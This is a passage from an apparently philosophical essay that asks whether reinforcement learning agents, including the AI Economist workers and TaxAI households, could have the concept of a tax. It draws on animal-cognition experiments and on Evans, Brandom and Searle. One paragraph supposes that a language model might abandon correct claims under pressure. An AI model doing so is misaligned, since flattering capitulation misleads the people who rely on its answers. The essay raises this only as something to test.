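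A learner with limited capacity may also do worse by trying to predict everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that choosing the model that best fits the observed transitions can miss a value-equivalent model that was available. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that value equivalence lets models ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Who gets the deducted coins is one such aspect if it never affects reward. Even a perfect model can distinguish only the states it is given, so it cannot represent the difference between the treasury and the hideout unless they are separate states.

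### Workers that see the tax rates

The workers in the AI Economist simulations receive much more information than the trading agent, including the tax rates. In the 2022 version of *The AI Economist*, four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. Building a house earns a worker 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

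At every step, a worker observes its surroundings, its possessions, its skills and the state of the market. It also receives the current tax rates, the rate that applies at its income so far that year, the time left in the year, and a sorted, anonymous list of the previous year's incomes. Workers in the untaxed simulations of the 2020 version of *The AI Economist* also received tax rates, all set to zero, so that the inputs had the same structure in every simulation.

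Each worker learns to maximise its utility, which rises with its coins *C* and falls with the total labour *L* it has performed:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in its utility, *u*. The number η controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. In the 2020 version, η was 0.23, so one more coin added about 0.35 to the utility of a worker with 100 coins, but only 0.20 for a worker with 1,000.

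The tax has seven income brackets, with boundaries copied from the 2018 US federal income tax, counting one coin as $1,000. At the US rates, which rise from 10% to 37%, a worker that earned 100 coins in a year would owe about 18.2 coins. The learning planner can set each bracket's rate anywhere from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the taxes and divides the revenue equally among the workers. This resembles a real tax much more closely than the trading agent's deduction, since the planner sets the same schedule for everyone and a worker's share of the revenue doesn't depend on how much it paid.

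A tax can make a house not worth building. Suppose one of four workers has 1,000 coins, earns 22.2 more for building a house and is taxed at 80%. It pays 17.76 coins in tax and gets 4.44 back as its share of the revenue, so it gains 8.88. Those coins add about 1.8 to its utility, but in the 2020 version the labour of building took away 2.1. Without the tax, the worker would have kept all 22.2 coins, which would have added about 4.5.

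A worker receives the full price of a house when it builds one but pays the tax only at the end of the year, up to 99 steps later. Its network has to learn to connect the two. Each worker also has a value function, whose estimates can be accurate only if they are lower when a large tax bill is coming.

The researchers trained the workers without taxes for 50 million steps, then with taxes for another 400 million in the 2020 version and 1 billion in the 2022 version. In the second phase, they gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set. In the 2022 version, they also made the planner's early choices highly random so that the workers would encounter many tax schedules. All the workers used the same network and behaved differently because they received different inputs. Training was model-free.

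In the 2020 version, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher than a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez on the researchers' measure, income equality multiplied by total income. In the 2022 version, the advantage was at least 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten in one of the layouts. These scores measure the planner's performance, so the workers' responses to the taxes are better evidence about the workers.

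### Earning more in some years than in others

The highest-skilled worker in the 2020 simulations alternated between years of high and low income, which reduced its tax. Alternating lowers the total tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the first 100 coins earned in a year are taxed at 40% and the rest at 10%. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two years owes 80 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it owes 50. With the rates reversed, the steady worker would owe 20 and the alternating one 50.

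The simulated workers followed this logic. They alternated under the Saez taxes and the planner's taxes, both of which had lower rates on some higher incomes, but not under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. The 2022 version of *The AI Economist* calls this tax gaming and distinguishes it from tax evasion, failing to report income. The workers could not hide income from the planner.

The researchers trained a separate set of workers under each tax system, so the workers that alternated and those that didn't were different networks, each adapted to its own taxes. The difference in their behavior therefore doesn't establish that a worker reads the rates and plans its income accordingly. Under the US schedule the rates never changed, so seeing them gave a worker no information. The planner's rates could change from year to year, which gave its workers more reason to use them, but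 a worker could still have learned a general habit of alternating without relying on the current year's rates. Showing a trained worker false rates while leaving the actual tax unchanged would test this. If it relied on the displayed rates, its pattern of work should change at once.

A worker can also respond to a tax rate without responding to its own tax. In the 2022 version, the two least skilled workers earned less when the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins was higher, although their own incomes were below that bracket. The most skilled worker, the builder, bought less wood and stone when the rate was high, so prices and sales fell. A high rate for that bracket in the input therefore predicts a large deduction for the builder and a weak market for the others. A gatherer that worked less after seeing the high rate would not be trying to reduce its own tax bill.

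Allowing for these doubts, it is reasonable to say that the workers' network stores something about the cost structure, and that this goes well beyond the trading agent's two numbers. The behaviour gives no reason to think the network also represents a public authority or a debt. If the programmers renamed the planner a gang that posts its rates, takes a share of everyone's income and divides the proceeds equally, every input and reward would stay the same. By the earlier proof, the trained network would also stay the same, apart from the effects of chance.

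The researchers also tested the taxes on people, who played a simplified version of the game for money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *The AI Economist* reports that these players read a tutorial explaining how taxes affected their income from each house, information no simulated worker received. But the screen also showed how many more houses it would be profitable to build that year. A player could follow that number without thinking about tax, so even people who understand taxes might play as cost learners.

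### Later simulations

Researchers have continued to combine reinforcement learning with economic policy. *Deep mechanism design* discusses taxes among the incentives a planner could use to encourage cooperation, and Rawat's survey has a section on multi-agent learning for policy design. This work is mainly about choosing good policies, which depends on how people or agents respond to a tax, not on whether they have the concept of one.

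*TaxAI* (Mi, Xia and colleagues, 2023) simulated up to 10,000 households, compared with a maximum of ten workers in the AI Economist. The households pay taxes on income, wealth and consumption, and decide how much to save and how many hours to work. They observe the wage rate, their own wealth and productivity, and averages for the richest 10% and the poorest 50% of households, but not the tax rates.

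Mi and colleagues compared three household policies: acting at random, a policy from a genetic algorithm, and a policy from MADDPG, a reinforcement learning method. The MADDPG households paid the least tax and achieved the highest utility. The researchers describe this as "tax evasion behavior", and elsewhere as tax avoidance.

The households with lower tax bills were not evading tax, because they have no action that would let them conceal income. They worked and consumed less than the others, which is enough to explain the lower bills when income and consumption are taxed. The comparison also does not show that they worked and consumed less because of the taxes. Work reduces utility in this simulation even when it is untaxed, so a household could learn to cut its hours simply because the extra pay was not worth the effort.

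## Tests for a concept: sorting, correcting errors and reusing what was learned

Households that work less in a taxed simulation might have worked less anyway, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they have any concept. Researchers who study animals face a similar problem, because a pigeon cannot tell them why it pecked. Some of them have asked what an animal must do to be credited with a concept. The least demanding answer is that it must sort examples of a kind from everything else. More demanding answers require it to notice its own sorting mistakes, or to use what it has learned in ways it was not trained to.

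### Pigeons and pictures of trees

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, showed colour slides to eleven pigeons. Four birds learned to pick out trees, three water, and four one particular woman. Each session had 80 slides, about half of which contained the target. In the first experiment, pecking a key earned food every 30 seconds on average if the slide showed a tree. Otherwise, pecking earned nothing and could keep the slide on the screen for longer. The slides covered all four New England seasons, and some of the trees were far away or partly hidden.

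After about 75 sessions, the researchers ran ten with slides the birds had never seen. They scored each session by estimating how often a tree slide would draw faster pecking than a slide without a tree. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The birds' median scores averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman. With 40 slides of each kind, a score of 0.85 means that the bird ranked about 1,360 of the 1,600 possible pairs correctly. At least three of the four birds in the tree experiment correctly rejected a picture of celery and one of a vine climbing a wall.

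Herrnstein and colleagues could not find any feature that all the tree pictures shared. They noted that green, for example, did not identify trees, since some trees were not green and some other things were. They compared the pigeons' categories to Wittgenstein's "family resemblance", in which the members of a class share overlapping features but no single feature is common to all of them.

According to *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, pigeons have since learned to sort paintings into cubist and impressionist, and images of human breast tissue into benign and malignant. It would be odd to conclude that they have the concept of cancer, because they respond to visible patterns that go with cancer, and the task doesn't require them to represent a disease.

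Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. Their clearest example is an ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, whose workers carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. They quote the biologist E. O. Wilson, who reported that the workers do the same with almost any object that smells of oleic acid, including a live nestmate. In an ordinary nest, the things that smell of oleic acid are dead ants, so the workers recognise dead ants without recognising them as dead.

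A person, too, could learn to pick distributors out of a heap of car parts by their shape without knowing what a distributor does. If she then learned what it does, she could identify one with an unusual shape and reject a lookalike. Allen and Hauser allow that pigeons may have concepts but argue that successful sorting isn't enough to establish it. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons probably reduce complicated picture categories to a few visual features, which is another reason for doubt.

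The trading agent cannot sort taxes from other payments. Suppose the programmer gives it a button, shows it a picture of a different payment each round, and rewards it with one coin for pressing the button when the payment is a tax. The agent has no input for the pictures. If half the payments are taxes, its estimate of the reward for pressing stays near half a coin, and it presses for taxes and thefts alike. An agent with a neural network and access to the pictures would probably do better. But if the taxes in its world always came in whole coins and the thefts did not, it might only have learned to recognise whole coins.

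### Noticing a mistake

Allen and Hauser want evidence that an animal can change what it takes as a sign of something. People, for example, once took a missing pulse as proof of death, but since the introduction of cardiopulmonary resuscitation they have treated it only as evidence. To make that change, they need some way of representing death apart from the sign.

Allen and Hauser propose a thought experiment in which researchers drug an animal so that it looks dead and let its companions watch it revive. Later they drug the same animal again, and then a different one. The companions might react to the first collapse as they would to a death, but not to the later ones. If they still reacted as they normally would to a death after seeing an animal killed, Allen and Hauser would count this as the strongest evidence of a concept. If they became suspicious only of the first animal, the result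 would be harder to interpret, because they might have a concept of death and think that this particular animal was faking. Allen and Hauser acknowledge that the experiment raises ethical problems.

In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen makes error detection central, arguing that researchers should look for animals that monitor their own sorting mistakes. He claims that only an internal representation reasonably called a concept could explain this ability, because an animal with only a cue would have no standard for judging that the cue had misled it.

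The trading agent updates its estimate after every prediction error, but those errors are only about how much trading yields, so they don't show that it meets this condition. Suppose the tax collector always wears a blue coat, and one day an impostor in a blue coat takes the usual 3 coins. A human trader who later sees the impostor arrested realises that she hasn't paid her tax, and next time she asks the collector for his papers. The trading agent is left with 7 coins, as it expected, so its prediction error is zero. If the real collector then takes another 3 coins for the same trade, the agent lowers its estimate from 7 to 5.5, as it would after any trade that left it with 4 coins.

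A more capable reward learner might learn to ask for papers after having to pay twice on a few occasions. It would then have found a better cue for avoiding a loss. So a test of error detection for taxes should show the agent evidence of its mistake that doesn't affect its payoff, such as the arrest, and then check whether it treats the next blue coat differently.

### The rat and the poison

Gareth Evans set a different kind of standard in *Reply* (1981), a paper about what speakers tacitly know of their language. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project*, recounts Evans's example of a rat that was sick after eating a certain food and now avoids it. Evans thought it was a mistake to say, as we casually might, that the rat believes the food is poisonous, because what someone does with a belief depends on what else she believes and wants.

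A person who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, as the rat does. She may also keep it away from her family, or give it to them if she wants to harm them. She may eat a little more of it each day to build up a tolerance, or eat just enough to make herself ill and get out of an appointment. Evans describes such a belief as "at the service of" indefinitely many projects, whereas the rat's state serves only one. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous therefore adds nothing to saying that the food made the rat sick and the rat now avoids it.

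Wright says we might change our minds about the rat if it carried some of the food to the place where an aggressor usually feeds, stopped its young from eating it, and put a little in the experimenter's tea.

By this standard, the trading agent's estimates are like the rat's aversion. When Q(trade) falls to 3, the agent rests, and the number has no other use. A merchant who believed the government had raised the tax on trades to 7 coins might rest too, but she might also warn a friend, put money aside for the bill, or say nothing and let a competitor run into debt. The agent can only trade or rest, so not warning anyone shouldn't count against it. But adding a "warn a friend" action would not help by itself because, as in the fishing example, what the agent had learned about trading would not carry over to the new action.

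Allen and Hauser similarly require that an animal be able to use what it learned in one way to guide its behaviour in other situations. They suggest recording the distress calls of infant vervet monkeys and, if an infant dies, playing its call to the mother. Mothers normally look towards a loudspeaker playing their infant's call. If a mother who had seen a leopard carry off her infant quickly stopped responding to its call, she might be using what she saw to interpret what she heard. But she might also have failed to hear the call, or mistaken it for another infant's.

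### Changing the value of a reward

Real rats can be more flexible than the one in Evans's example, as experiments on outcome devaluation show. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, were the first to report the effect with food and illness. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the procedure:

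1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Some of the rats then ate pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats also had both the pellets and the illness, but not together. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second.
3. Both groups could press the lever again, but no pellets arrived. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

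The lever produced no pellets in the final test, so that the rats had to rely on what they already knew. If it had produced pellets, they could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty.

A rat that stored only a value for pressing would have failed the test. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 at first and −1 after the illness, as in the computer simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. The illness followed eating, not pressing, so a stored value of 1 for pressing would stay at 1. A rat that had stored "pressing brings pellets" could combine this with its new dislike of pellets and value pressing at −1. So the rats that pressed less had probably stored something about which outcome the lever produced, as well as how good pressing was.

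The rats may have learned something about the pellets without believing that the pellets were poisonous. In several later experiments, Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats earn sucrose and then made them ill, just once. The rats later pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again since the illness. A person who believed that a drink was poisonous would stop working for it without tasting it again. However, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less after a single pairing with illness, even without another taste.

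Balleine and colleagues think the results differ because some actions are closer to the reward than others. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever or the reverse, and eventually rewarded them with sucrose. Half the rats became ill immediately afterwards and half six hours later. In a test the next day, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the groups did not differ on the first. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. Information an animal has about an outcome may therefore affect one of its actions and not another.

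The amount of training can matter too. Adams found that rats pressed less for a devalued reward after moderate training but not after much more training, and later studies replicated this. The usual explanation is that pressing becomes a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever without the rat considering the outcome. But long training doesn't always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after having alcohol beforehand.

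The effect is also hard to find in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three more experiments, in which people learned over three days that pressing a key made a reward more likely. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, they reduced their pressing as much as people with less training did.

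A version of outcome devaluation could test whether an agent has stored where its deducted coins go. Suppose they go into a public chest. After the agent has learned to trade, it learns separately that coins in the chest pay for a wall that protects its house from floods. An agent that had stored "trading puts coins in the chest" might trade more, even before any trade had brought it a better payoff. The trading agent would not, because it has no record of the chest. Passing would show that an agent had learned more than a cost, but not that it had the concept of a tax, because a gang could also keep a chest and build a wall.

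### Chimpanzees and what others see

Passing a test also doesn't always show what an animal understands. Psychologists disagree about whether chimpanzees represent what another animal sees or have only learned rules about how it behaves, though Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) write that nearly everyone thinks there is something uniquely human about how people reason about mental states.

Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee can reach two bananas. A dominant chimpanzee is facing one of them, and a screen stands between him and the other. The low-ranking chimpanzee takes the banana behind the screen. She may represent that her rival cannot see it, or she may have learned to leave food alone when a dominant animal is facing it with nothing in the way.

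More experiments of the same kind will not easily decide between these explanations. A chimpanzee cannot directly observe what her rival sees, so she would have to infer it from his face and the position of the screen, and then use it to predict what he will do. A sceptic can always propose that she predicts his behaviour directly from the face and the screen, in which case both explanations imply that she will choose the same banana. The same problem arises for an agent that sees a tax notice and stops trading. It may have inferred that it would owe a tax, or it may have predicted a loss directly from the notice.

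One possible test uses the animal's own experience. Suppose researchers make two screens that look the same from a distance, but only one of them is see-through from up close. One group of chimpanzees plays with the see-through screen and the other with the opaque one. Neither group has watched another animal behind either screen, so neither could have learned a rule about how others behave there. Each chimpanzee then watches a rival go behind the screen she knows while someone moves food. If only the chimpanzees who played with the see-through screen expect the rival to go to the food's new location, they are probably using what they could see from behind the screen.

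A sceptic could reply that the second group learned only that they themselves could not react to things from behind the screen, and assumed the same of others. They could do this without any concept of seeing. The test cannot rule this explanation out, but it is more complicated than the original rule about faces and screens, because it requires the chimpanzees to apply a lesson about themselves to another animal.

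### Four tests for a tax

Researchers could design similar tests for an artificial agent if it has more inputs and actions than the trading agent. The agent's first response matters most, because it could learn the right response from rewards later. Each test also needs a comparison with a loss of the same size that isn't a tax.

One test introduces a tax that looks unlike any the agent has paid. Suppose the agent has paid taxes in coins at the market and has also lost coins to thieves. It has learned that it can visit the town hall, for 1 coin, to get back any tax it has overpaid but nothing that a thief took. It then starts milling grain, which the law taxes at one sack in ten. In one case, the collector takes two sacks in ten by mistake. In the other, a gang that usually takes one sack in ten takes two. An agent that went to the town hall only in the first case would have carried over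 to grain something that distinguishes taxes from thefts.

The experimenter would have to make sure that the new tax was unfamiliar to the agent and not just to people. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species* describes pigeons that learned a matching task with red and green and then did fairly well with yellow and blue. This didn't show that they had grasped the idea of matching, because pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the new colours were not really new to them. In the same way, a market tax and a milling tax might both come with an official stamp, and the agent could be responding to the stamp.

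Another test is to announce that the tax has ended. The trading agent had to make an exploratory trade to discover a repeal. The workers in the AI Economist simulations might do better, since they receive the current tax rates as an input. But if they have already earned more when the displayed rates were zero, they could respond to zeros without understanding that the tax had been abolished. The news should therefore reach the agent through a channel that has never accompanied a change in its payoff from trading. For example, a town crier who has previously announced only bridge closures could announce that the council has abolished the tax.

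For comparison, the crier could announce that the council has abolished theft. A person would go back to trading after hearing that the tax was abolished, but would be wise to wait after hearing the same about theft. The council can end a tax by changing the law, but it can't end theft that way because theft is already illegal. An agent that resumed trading after both announcements might have learned only that the crier's news is reliable.

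A third test lets the agent shift the loss onto a rival, as the rat does when it carries poisoned food to an aggressor. Suppose the tax office charges whoever the register lists as the owner of a stall, while the thief robs the stall nearest the gate. The agent is the registered owner of the stall nearest the gate. It can put the rival's name in the register or swap places with the rival. The table shows how much the agent would keep from a trade that earns 10 coins.

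| What the agent does | If the tax office takes 3 coins | If the thief takes 3 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Puts the rival's name in the register | 10 | 7 |
| Swaps places with the rival | 7 | 10 |

A person who knew how the tax office and the thief each chose whom to take money from could pick the right move the first time, while an agent without that information could try both moves and learn from the payoffs which one worked. If an agent chose correctly at once in both situations, it would have distinguished a loss that depends on who is legally responsible from one that depends on where people stand. It might still treat the register only as something that controls the loss, so a further test could check whether it can use the register for other purposes, such as working out whom to ask for a contribution to the bill.

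The fourth test is to predict what another taxed agent will do. When the deduction is 7 coins, an agent that earns 10 from trading does better by resting. A neighbour who earns 13 keeps 6, so he should trade. An agent that expected everyone to act as it does would wrongly predict that he rests. But an agent could get the right answer by subtraction alone, so the test needs someone whose behaviour depends on the kind of payment. Hart's puzzled man, who wants to obey the law, trades if a deduction of 3 coins is a tax and rests if it is a fine. An agent that considered only the payoffs would expect him to do the same in both cases.

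The experimenter could also copy the design with the two screens. Some agents would discover that a purple badge exempts them from the 7-coin tax, while others would find that an identical badge does nothing. Each agent would then see another trader, who knows what his badge does, put one on. If agents in the first group expected him to trade and agents in the second expected him to rest, this would show that an agent can use its own experience of the badge to predict what someone else will do. To find out whether the agent understood it as a tax exemption, the experimenter would have to compare the badge with a charm that wards off thieves.

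### Failing for other reasons

An agent might fail these tests even though it has the concept. An honest accountant would fail a test that required falsifying the register, because they would refuse to do it. In the original trading game, nobody could pass any of the four tests, because the only options are to trade and to rest. Allen and Hauser consider a monkey that responds to dead monkeys but not to dead trees. The monkey may lack the concept of death, or it may not realise or care that trees can die. A heavily trained rat that keeps pressing for a devalued pellet may have information about the pellet that its habit prevents it from using.

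The experimenter can rule out some of these possibilities beforehand. If the test requires the agent to alter the register, the experimenter should first check that it can, and that it does when a sign promises 3 coins for doing so. If the agent did this readily but never altered the register to avoid a tax, that would be better evidence that something was missing. We don't need to rely on failures in the trading agent's case, because we already know that neither of its two numbers distinguishes a tax from any other loss.

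### Having a concept to some degree

The tests might also seem to demand a yes or no, when having a concept may be a matter of degree. Allen and Hauser discuss a view, which they associate with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that a concept can be understood only as part of a network of concepts. If so, they say, an animal's concepts match human ones to the extent that the networks are alike. A child who knows that shops collect tax for the government, but has never heard of a tax on land, might then have part of an adult's concept.

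An artificial agent could also pass some tests and fail others. It might claim a refund for the milling tax but ignore the announcement of a repeal, or predict the puzzled man correctly but be unable to shift a tax onto a rival. Listing what such an agent can do would be more informative than arguing about whether it has the concept, and would avoid having to decide how many tests it must pass. Allen and Hauser give no such number, and they do not claim that their conditions are necessary or sufficient for having a concept.

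Having a concept may be a matter of degree, but that doesn't support the claim that the trading agent has learned about taxes. If its response to a 3-coin loss showed a slight concept of a tax, it would equally show a slight concept of a theft, a fine and a hole in a purse. An agent has begun to learn the concept of a tax only if it can do something with taxes that it doesn't do with every other loss of the same size.

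## Whether the concept of a tax needs inference, language and institutions

Pigeons can learn to pick out trees because trees, though varied, look different from most other things. Taxes have no distinctive appearance, so having the concept of a tax may require more than having the concept *red* or *food*, which a thinker can connect to a colour she sees or to things that end her hunger. Some philosophers think a thinker must be able to recombine her thoughts, others think she must grasp what follows from them, and others think she needs a language.

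### Recombining thoughts

In 1982, Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint. It implies that someone who can think "this trade is taxed" must also be able to think "that gift is taxed" and "this trade is free", whether or not she believes them. Evans's idea is that a thought has parts, and that anyone who has the parts can use them in other thoughts.

Someone with concepts of ten things and eight properties can combine these 18 parts into 80 simple thoughts. A creature without reusable parts would need 80 separate states, and acquiring one would not help it acquire the next. It might behave sensibly in all 80 situations, but by Evans's standard it would have no concepts.

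Philosophers disagree about how freely a creature must be able to recombine its concepts to count as having them. Peter Carruthers's paper *Invertebrate Minds* describes a strong version of the requirement, on which the creature must be able to think all possible combinations of its concepts. This looks too strict, because a bookkeeper may be unable to make sense of "Tuesday is taxed at 30 per cent", but it would be odd to conclude that she lacks the concept of a tax, or of Tuesday. *The generality of particular thought* requires only "some reasonable range" of combinations. Even with that limit, it objects to two arguments for a strong version before defending a weaker one.

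Some very simple minds may meet a weak version of the generality constraint. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions, rejects some as ill-motivated, and argues that the rest support the view that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, responds to Carruthers's earlier work by arguing that honeybees do not meet the constraint. Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, also does not require language, but she does require thinkers to recombine their representations spontaneously as well as systematically. A merchant who worries in bed about next year's tax meets the spontaneity requirement because nothing around her prompts the thought, whereas an animal that could think of a tax only when it saw the collector would not.

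On a very lenient version, the trading agent might have a concept of what an action yields, because either of its two numbers could be 7 or 4. But neither number has a part that stands for the deduction, so the agent has nothing to carry over from trades to gifts.

The agent that reads the deduction from a signpost and subtracts it from the gross earnings of any action comes closer to meeting the Generality Constraint. It uses the same figure for trading and fishing, so a lenient philosopher might call that figure a concept. But the agent would do the same calculations if a gang had put up the signpost. The Generality Constraint concerns only how the parts of thoughts combine, so a system that meets it may have a concept, but we need other evidence to say that it is the concept of a tax.

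### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom looks for that evidence in what a thinker can infer. Wanderer's *Parrots* recounts that Brandom often introduces his view by asking how a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" at red things differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom grants that both have a "reliable differential responsive disposition", meaning that they respond in one way to red things and in another way to everything else. Thermostats and land mines have such dispositions too.

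We could say that the person, unlike the parrot, is aware of the colour and understands her remark. Brandom thinks this is true but uninformative until someone explains what understanding is. On his account, to understand a claim is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it (Brandom 2018).

| | "That's red" | "Those 3 coins were a tax" |
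|---|---|---|
| What the speaker must also accept | It has a colour | A public authority levied them under a rule. The trader owed them. She could have evaded the charge by hiding the sale. She can dispute the amount. The authority can repeal the charge. |
| What would entitle her to say it | A look at it in good light | The text of the law, or a receipt from the tax office |
| What she must rule out | It is green all over | The trader gave the coins freely. A thief took them. They paid for an inspection. |

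On this account, *red* needs inferences too, so the two concepts differ in how much they depend on inference, not in kind. The parrot at least responds to the colour itself. Someone could train it to squawk "tax" whenever it saw an official stamp, but a stamp is only evidence of a tax, so the bird would not be responding to the tax itself.

It is hard to say how many of the inferences a thinker must draw to have the concept of a tax. If she had to draw all of them, an accountant and her client would rarely share the concept. It is more sensible to require only enough of them to separate taxes from fees, thefts and accidents. The agent with the signpost doesn't meet this requirement, because it infers only how much it will keep and which action yields the most.

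Unlike a parrot with one sentence, a language model can write out every entry in the table. It is less clear whether the model makes claims in Brandom's sense, which requires committing oneself and taking responsibility for what one has said. If a person says that a payment was a tax and then learns that it paid for an inspection, others expect her to withdraw the claim or explain herself. A model that gave up correct claims under pressure as readily as mistaken ones would produce the right sentences without keeping to the commitments that go with them. One would have to test a given model to find out whether it does this. Even a model that kept to its commitments might not count as responsible for them, if responsibility requires that other speakers can hold it to account.

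### Searle on institutional facts

John Searle's work on institutional facts, which hold only because people collectively accept a rule or status, suggests a more direct reason why the concept of a tax might need language. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives the example of a twenty-dollar bill, which is money because of people's attitudes and a long legal story about the Treasury, not because of its physics and chemistry. The fact that it is money is still objective in the sense that a person can be wrong about it. In the same way, a trader who believes she owes no tax may be mistaken, although no one would owe any tax if people did not accept the system.

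Searle writes the general form of such facts as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, three coins handed over at the town hall count as payment of a tax. He calls the Y a status function, a function that a thing can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status. His example is a village wall that kept people out by its height until it decayed into a line of stones. The stones are too low to keep anyone out, but they still mark a boundary if everyone accepts that they are not supposed to cross them. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle lists income tax among the status functions and points out that they never occur alone. He pays his income tax with money from a bank account that his employer pays into, and the money, the account and the employer are all institutional too.

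Status functions come with rights and duties. Someone with a duty has a reason to act that doesn't depend on what she wants. The trading agent has no such reasons, because it adjusts its behaviour only to the number of coins it keeps.

Searle denies that his dog can see a touchdown, which is a score in American football. He could train the dog to bark whenever a man carries a ball across a line, and the same light would reach the dog's eyes and his own. But the dog has no way of representing the crossing as a score, and nothing in the physical scene supplies one. Applied to taxes, his reasoning goes like this:

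1. A payment is a tax only if people collectively accept a rule that makes it one.
2. People can accept such a rule only if they represent payments as having a certain status, such as being owed to the state.
3. The physical facts do not supply the content of that representation, so people need symbols for it.
4. So taxes cannot exist without language.
5. So no one can represent a tax without language.

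### From existence to representation

The fifth statement does not follow from the fourth. Plastic would not exist without chemists, but a dog can recognise its plastic bowl without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, even if taxes exist because people talk, an agent without language might still learn about them, as it might learn about the tides.

Searle has a better argument for the fifth statement, which skips the fourth and applies the third to each thinker separately. Coins leave a purse the same way whether a tax collector or a thief takes them. If only symbols can make a thought about taxation rather than theft, then everyone who thinks about a tax needs symbols, regardless of who created it.

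The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is most convincing for a single event. Over a longer period, a tax leaves traces that a theft does not. A bill comes first, an overpayment leads to a refund, officials seize the goods of those who don't pay, and collection stops after a vote. A touchdown also leaves traces, such as a change on the scoreboard. An agent that observed these traces of a tax for long enough could form an internal state that represented whatever connects the bill, the refund and the seizure. The content of that state would come from a combination of physical facts.

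Searle would probably reply that the agent had learned to predict what officials do but had not represented a debt. He says much the same about animal groups, whose members respond in the right way to an alpha male but, in his view, recognise no rights or obligations. Hart's outsider similarly records that traders lose 3 coins but misses that they owe them. The reply is a good one, but it shows only that the agent needs some way to represent owing, which need not involve words.

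Searle also means language "in the broadest sense" and does not require relative clauses or the rest of a full grammar. A creature has to be able to symbolise a thing as having a status that its physical structure does not give it. If a private internal state can do that, the fifth statement says little more than that representing a tax requires a way to represent it, which an agent without words might have. Searle's earlier definition was narrower and, according to Tieffenbach in *The Sounds of Institutional Facts*, required linguistic symbols to be conventional and public. On that definition the fifth statement makes a stronger claim, but the argument no longer supports it, because it gives no reason why a private state could not symbolise such a status.

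### Institutions without words

Other critics doubt that even the institutions need language. Tieffenbach quotes a review by Colin McGinn, who agrees that marriage requires the concept of marriage but questions whether people who have the concept and apply it to couples must also utter the word. Elsewhere McGinn points to ants, which mark their territory with chemicals that do not physically stop an intruder. If that is a frontier, creating one does not require language. However, the ants are a weak counterexample unless they treat crossing the line as breaking a rule, and a chemical that merely repels strangers would explain the same behaviour.

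Searle holds that points in a game can exist only where people have symbols for counting them. Tieffenbach replies that a spectator could fold down a finger for each point. Searle had considered a similar case, with a pile of stones, and classed the stones as linguistic symbols. Tieffenbach finds this astounding, since stones are not words. She then imagines that everyone at a match has a moment of amnesia just as a player makes a touchdown, so nobody represents the new score in any way. She thinks the team has still scored six points, and that it is unfair that no one counted them.

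Searle could answer that a single score may go unnoticed as long as people represent the general rule. Similarly, a trader whose sales passed a threshold at midnight may owe tax this morning although neither she nor the tax office has noticed. She owes it because a legislature had already written the rule down. *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* examines the philosopher Barry Smith's related view that some institutional facts hold whether or not anyone believes in them. A particular debt may therefore not depend on anyone's thinking of it, but the rule behind it still needs an explanation.

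Money is a promising case for critics who think people could have the rule without language. The economist Carl Menger explains money by the choices of self-interested individuals. On his theory, a fisherman accepts shells for his fish because he expects the baker to accept them for bread, and nobody has to assign the shells a status. But in *Searle and Menger on Money*, Tieffenbach (2010) finds that the assumption of self-interest prevents Menger from explaining the rights and duties that institutions involve. That gap might be acceptable in a theory of money but not in a theory of taxes, because a tax without a duty to pay is hard to tell from a gunman's demand.

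The critics' best case is therefore a practice in which people have a duty but no words for it. In *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, Frank Hindriks takes institutions to be normative structures that people collectively accept, and argues that Searle overestimates the role of language in them. In *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, he adds that formulas such as "X counts as Y" are a matter of wording, and that they bring out an underlying reality in which institutions enable and constrain what people do. For example, villagers might each bring a tenth of their harvest to a common store. When one brings less, the others glare at him, and he looks ashamed and fetches another sack. They seem to have a rule and to hold each other to it, though none of them has a word for what they are doing. It is hard to deny that this is at least close to a tax.

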